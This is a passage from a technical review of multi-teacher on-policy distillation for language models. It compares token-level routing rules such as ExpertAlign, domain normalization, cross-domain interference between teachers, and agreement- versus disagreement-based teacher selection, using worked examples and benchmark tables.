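Suppose the student is solving x² = 3x and the next word could be "factor" or "divide". "Factor" is better because dividing both sides by x loses the solution x = 0. The teachers' starting model gave "factor" a probability of 0.1. The student already gives it 0.3, and this time it writes "factor". The table shows how three teachers would judge that word and what the student would learn under each rule.

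| | Mathematics teacher | Code teacher | Instruction teacher | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "factor" | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.12 | – |
| Score for "factor" | +0.69 | −0.41 | −0.92 | – |
| Weights, equal mixing | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.21 |
| Weights, confidence | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.76 | −0.76 |
| Weights, disagreement | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.18 | +0.37 |
| Weights, specialist direction | 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.69 |

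Equal mixing and selecting by confidence both push the student away from the right word. The instruction teacher is the most confident only because it has hardly changed from the starting model, which strongly preferred "divide". ExpertAlign ignores this teacher because it has changed so little. It also ignores the code teacher, whose training raised the probability of "factor" only from 0.1 to 0.2. The student's probability is already higher than that, so following the code teacher would lower it.

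ExpertAlign does not check whether a specialist learned something true. If training had lowered the instruction teacher's probability for "factor" from 0.1 to 0.02, its correction would match its training almost perfectly. The teacher would get about half the weight, and the combined score would fall to about −1.0.

The 4-billion-parameter student starts as the same model the teachers started from. The lists e and d are then identical for every teacher, so ExpertAlign begins by weighting the teachers equally. The weights become unequal only as the student learns, and a teacher loses its influence on a token once the student has moved as far from the starting model as that teacher did.

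### Results with and without domain labels

The team trained students on two sets of prompts. One combined 30,000 general chat prompts with 30,000 mathematics prompts that called for running code, and had no labels matching prompts to teachers. The other had about 66,000 prompts labeled as mathematics, code or instruction following, but the token-level rules did not use those labels.

The standard method needs a domain label for every prompt, so the team used another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to label the unlabeled set from each prompt and its reference answer. It classified 51% of the examples as instruction following, 46% as mathematics and 3% as code. Human annotators agreed with 262 of the 300 labels they checked. Most of the disagreements were over problems that the model had labeled code and the annotators labeled mathematics.

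The table gives the students' average percentage scores on nine benchmarks. Before training, the larger student scored 36.02 and the smaller one 27.08. The three teachers, each tested only in its own domain, averaged 52.13.

| Method | 4B student, unlabeled | 4B student, labeled | 1.7B student, unlabeled | 1.7B student, labeled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mixing | 47.88 | 48.16 | 34.49 | 35.78 |
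| Confidence | 48.06 | 50.46 | 34.65 | 37.53 |
| Disagreement | 50.30 | 52.47 | 36.70 | 37.49 |
| Specialist direction | 53.76 | 54.58 | 38.58 | 40.19 |
| Standard method, one teacher per prompt | 48.76 | 50.63 | 36.33 | 37.52 |
| Open-MOPD, one teacher per prompt with domains rebalanced | 49.41 | 52.37 | 34.02 | 39.08 |

On the unlabeled prompts, ExpertAlign beat the standard method by five points with the larger student. Part of that lead may come from the labels, which left the code teacher with fewer than 2,000 of the 60,000 prompts. On the labeled set, which is a fairer test, ExpertAlign still led by 3.95 points, and its lead averaged 3.76 points over three training runs with different random seeds.

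Open-MOPD chooses a teacher for each prompt the same way the standard method does, but adjusts how much each domain contributes to training. In the three repeated runs, it gained 1.87 points over the standard method, half as much as ExpertAlign did. With the smaller student on labeled prompts, ExpertAlign led Open-MOPD by 1.11 points, which could be due to chance.

Relying on the teachers' confidence did little better than mixing them equally on the unlabeled prompts, because confidence mostly reflects a teacher's general habits. The mathematics teacher was the most confident of the three on about 70% of tokens, whatever the student was writing. Correcting for each teacher's usual confidence raised the smaller student's score by less than 0.2 points.

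ExpertAlign rarely picks a single teacher. It kept all three on 37% to 51% of tokens, depending on the experiment, and dropped all three on at most 2.5%. Dropping the misaligned teachers and averaging the rest equally gave the larger student a score of 52.91 on labeled prompts, so most of the gain over mixing all three equally came from dropping teachers. The extra calculations made training about 18% slower per token than the standard method.

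### What the other teachers add

*MOPD-Router* tested whether teachers help outside their own domains by restricting ExpertAlign to the teacher named by each prompt's label. The larger student's score fell from 54.58 to 51.83, and the smaller student's from 40.19 to 37.79.

When only one teacher is left, the rule can only accept or skip that teacher's score for each token. Skipping alone therefore accounts for 1.20 points of the larger student's 3.95-point lead over the standard method, and the other teachers account for the remaining 2.75.

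Restoring the other teachers raised the larger student's instruction-following score by 4.5 points but its mathematics score by only 1.2. The instruction teacher has the fewest labeled prompts, so it may have gained most from also being able to score mathematics and code answers. But scoring more answers cannot be the whole explanation, because equal mixing, which lets every teacher score every answer, did worse than the standard method.

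The team also averaged ExpertAlign's weights over each answer and applied the same mixture to every token in it. The larger student then scored 52.61 and the smaller one 36.57, below the 37.52 the smaller one scored with the standard method. Changing teachers within an answer therefore helped both students.

### A study in which changing teachers did not help

*Beyond Teacher Assignment*, also from September 2026, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. As the previous section described, its students learned little mathematics because feedback from the instruction-following specialist overwhelmed the rest. Li and colleagues tried two other ways of assigning teachers before they changed the strength of the feedback. One averaged the teachers' probabilities. The other used, for each whole answer, the single teacher that assigned the student's answer the lowest probability.

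The rescaling that worked, called domain normalization, keeps the assignment by label. In each batch, it multiplies every score in a domain by

w = σ_all / σ_d

where σ_d is the standard deviation of the token scores in that domain, σ_all is the standard deviation over all domains together, and w stays between 0.25 and 4. For the 4-billion-parameter student's first batch, mathematics scores varied half as much as the whole batch, so the method doubled them. Instruction-following scores varied 2.93 times as much, so it multiplied them by 0.34. A score's sign never changes, so a token that the teacher encouraged is still encouraged.

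The next table shows how each change affected the average score on six benchmarks, in points relative to ordinary label routing. Li and colleagues did not test the single-domain changes at the largest size.

| Change | 9B | 4B | 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the teachers | −0.41 | −0.69 | +0.30 |
| Choose one teacher per answer | −0.25 | +0.28 | −0.07 |
| Double the mathematics scores only | – | +1.20 | +0.27 |
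| Cut the instruction scores to a quarter only | – | +1.79 | +2.19 |
| Normalize all domains | +1.17 | +2.24 | +2.36 |

Reducing the instruction specialist's influence produced most of the gain. It even raised mathematics scores by about three points, although the mathematics teaching had not changed. The instruction specialist's feedback was also inconsistent. When Li and colleagues split the prompts in half and compared the updates computed from each half, the similarity was 0.41 for instruction following and almost 0.9 for mathematics and code, on a scale where 1 means the same direction.

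The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that averaging the teachers was no real improvement over using domain labels to choose one. Neither alternative that Li and colleagues tried could switch teachers within an answer. In *MOPD-Router*, switching teachers within an answer raised scores by at least two points.

Li and colleagues also used different models for their main tests, from the newer Qwen3.5 family. They had earlier tested a Qwen3-4B student, the model used in *MOPD-Router*. Label routing already taught that student a good deal of mathematics, and normalization changed the average by only 0.02 points. Its mathematics scores needed no amplification. The imbalance that normalization corrects may therefore have been mild in *MOPD-Router*, leaving more room for routing to help. But Open-MOPD's gain there shows that some imbalance remained.

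The length of training may matter as well. Li and colleagues' students learned from about 41,000 of their own answers. The students in *MOPD-Router* learned from nearly five times as many on the labeled prompts, with a learning rate ten times as high. A rule like ExpertAlign mixes the teachers equally at first when the student is the model they were trained from, so it would have had less time to become selective in Li and colleagues' shorter runs.

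Token routing may also rebalance feedback as a side effect. Under label routing, the instruction teacher's scores count in full on every instruction prompt. Under ExpertAlign, the other two teachers together receive more than half the weight on those prompts, which reduces the influence of a teacher whose scores are extreme. Combining ExpertAlign with domain normalization would show how much the two gains overlap, but neither team tried it.

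### Teachers that pull against each other

A teacher assigned to one domain can also affect the student's performance in others. Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, trained students with a single teacher on mathematics prompts and then tested them on code. When the student and teacher came from the same base model, the student approached its teacher's level in code without seeing any coding prompts. But when one mathematics specialist was worse at science than its student, learning from it lowered the student's science score.

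The student seems to pick up a teacher's general way of reasoning rather than answers to particular problems. Problems the teacher never solved were as useful for training as problems it always solved.

With two teachers, these influences compete. Li, Kong and colleagues combined JustRL, which is strong in mathematics, with Nemotron, which is strong in science and instruction following. They varied each teacher's share of a fixed number of prompts. On most tests, the student's score moved toward the score of the teacher with the larger share, even in domains assigned to the other teacher. When they used the teachers one after the other, the student's science score rose under Nemotron, then fell under JustRL.

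A student learns more easily from a teacher that shares its base model. In another experiment, the mathematics teacher came from a different base model than the student, while the science teacher came from the same one and was also excellent at mathematics. Giving the mathematics teacher more prompts lowered the student's scores on all four mathematics tests, because it displaced the science teacher, from which the student could learn more easily. Choosing teachers by domain label would therefore have assigned mathematics prompts to the wrong teacher.

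This differs from Zhou and colleagues' finding that poor labels for one skill hardly affected the others. Their students learned from written labels. In on-policy distillation, students learn from token probabilities, which also convey a teacher's habits, and this may be why the damage spreads further. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* tested only pairs of teachers with fixed routing, so it doesn't show whether token-level routing would keep the damage from spreading.

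Some domains are easier to learn together than others. In *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a student could learn mathematics and code together with little loss. When they paired medicine with either one, the two domains' updates conflicted in many of the network's layers, and the student ended up worse at medicine than one trained on medicine alone.

Their remedy is to run the same answer through the other specialist too. For each token, the method compares how far each teacher's probability has shifted from that of a shared reference model. If both teachers have raised the probability, or both have lowered it, the assigned teacher's feedback becomes stronger. If one has raised it and the other has lowered it, the feedback becomes weaker. If the other specialist has hardly changed it, the feedback stays about the same, so a medical specialist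 can still teach things that the mathematics specialist's training barely affected. A second step removes part of any update that would push the student away from the other specialist.

Where conflict was high, this raised medical accuracy by 5.6 to 8.8 points over ordinary label routing. Tian and colleagues use the mathematics specialist's output only to judge whether a medical lesson is likely to make the student worse at mathematics, not as an authority on medicine.

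### Can a student beat every specialist?

In *MOPD-Router*, the larger student averaged 54.58, compared with 52.13 for the specialists in their own domains. It beat the mathematics specialist by about 3.4 points and the code specialist by about 3.9, but trailed the instruction specialist by about 1.7. The smaller student scored far below its larger teachers.

In *Beyond the Best Teacher*, Lu, Chen and Tang (2026) built specialists to complement each other within a single domain. They trained the first teacher on all the problems and each later one on the problems that no earlier teacher solved more than half the time. Each domain had four teachers, each with 1.7 billion parameters, the same size as the student.

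The student's average score was higher than the best teacher's average in all three domains: 16.70 against 16.37 in mathematics, 20.83 against 19.23 in code, and 28.50 against 26.67 in instruction following. But when compared with the highest-scoring teacher for each of the seven mathematics benchmarks, the student tied on one and scored lower on six. Its average was still higher because each teacher was weak on different benchmarks.

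Taking the best teacher's score on each benchmark separately would give a mathematics average of 17.74. The student beat the best single teacher by 0.33 points, about 24% of the gap between that teacher's average and 17.74. A lead this small could be chance, though a 4-billion-parameter version beat its best teacher by 1.42 points.

Whether the student beat the best teacher depended on how the four teachers' feedback was combined. Averaging it gave 15.81 in mathematics, and giving more weight to teachers that did well on a problem gave 15.99, both below the best teacher. The student passed the best teacher only after Lu and colleagues added a term for problems on which one teacher was clearly better than the others. On those problems, the term trains the student to favor the tokens that this teacher preferred much more strongly than the others did, a preference that plain averaging weakens.

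Choosing the best teacher for each problem required correct answers, because a program checked 16 attempts by every teacher at every training problem. Like reverse distillation, this method therefore depends on tasks that a program can grade.

### Agreement or disagreement with the student

Co-supervised learning relies on the specialist that agrees most with the student. The disagreement rule in *MOPD-Router* does roughly the reverse, and it beat equal mixing in all four settings. But *Compatibility Matters* (Wei, Woo and colleagues, 2026) describes another token-level method that succeeded by using agreement.

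Each prompt combined a competition mathematics problem with a request for a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. A 4-billion-parameter student learned from a mathematics specialist of the same size and a kernel specialist twice as large. For every token, the router picked the teacher whose probabilities were closest to the student's.

The student solved both parts in at least one of 16 attempts on 29.30% of the test prompts, compared with 20.12% for a student taught only by the mathematics specialist. Oracle routing within the answer, which used the mathematics teacher for the mathematics section and the kernel teacher for the code, gave only 20.90%. Choosing teachers by confidence gave 19.14%, while choosing them by closeness gave 28.52% under the same version of the training loss.

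Confidence worked better than closeness in a second experiment, which covered only kernels. The student's first attempt was correct 22.44% of the time with confidence and 14.25% with closeness. Wei and colleagues explain the reversal with a simplified model in which a teacher's effect on the student depends on how well its internal representation matches the student's and how strong its preferences are. In this model, closeness is the better guide when the teachers differ mainly in how well they match the student, and confidence is better when they are equally unlike the student. They argue that the teachers in the second experiment were equally unlike the student because neither belonged to its model family. The explanation is incomplete, since the same kernel specialist taught in both experiments and only the other teacher changed.

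Agreement and disagreement with the student can each be useful, depending on whether a competent teacher is hard to find. On ImageNet, agreement with the student's rough guess usually showed which specialist had learned that kind of object. The specialists in *MOPD-Router* all started from the same capable model and are reasonably competent everywhere, so it is easy to find one that can handle the token. The router should choose one that differs from the student, because the student learns nothing from a teacher that matches it.

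The student must also be able to use the difference. When *MOPD-Router* dropped the requirement that student and teacher share likely candidates, the smaller student's score on unlabeled prompts fell from 36.70 to 34.12. The larger student, whose likely candidates already overlapped more with the teachers', did slightly better without the requirement. Choosing the closest teacher, as Wei and colleagues do, may also work because the student still trains on a difference, but one small enough to learn from.

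Disagreement with the student is a much riskier guide to choosing a teacher when the teachers are weak. A dog-breed specialist shown a truck disagrees strongly with the student and is wrong. ExpertAlign might not catch this, because the specialist's training taught it to call things dogs. The rule worked in *MOPD-Router* because reinforcement learning had rewarded the teachers for good answers in their own domains, and because what they learned there was rarely harmful elsewhere. The rule also needs a copy of each teacher from before it specialized, and no such copy exists for a human expert such as a cardiologist.
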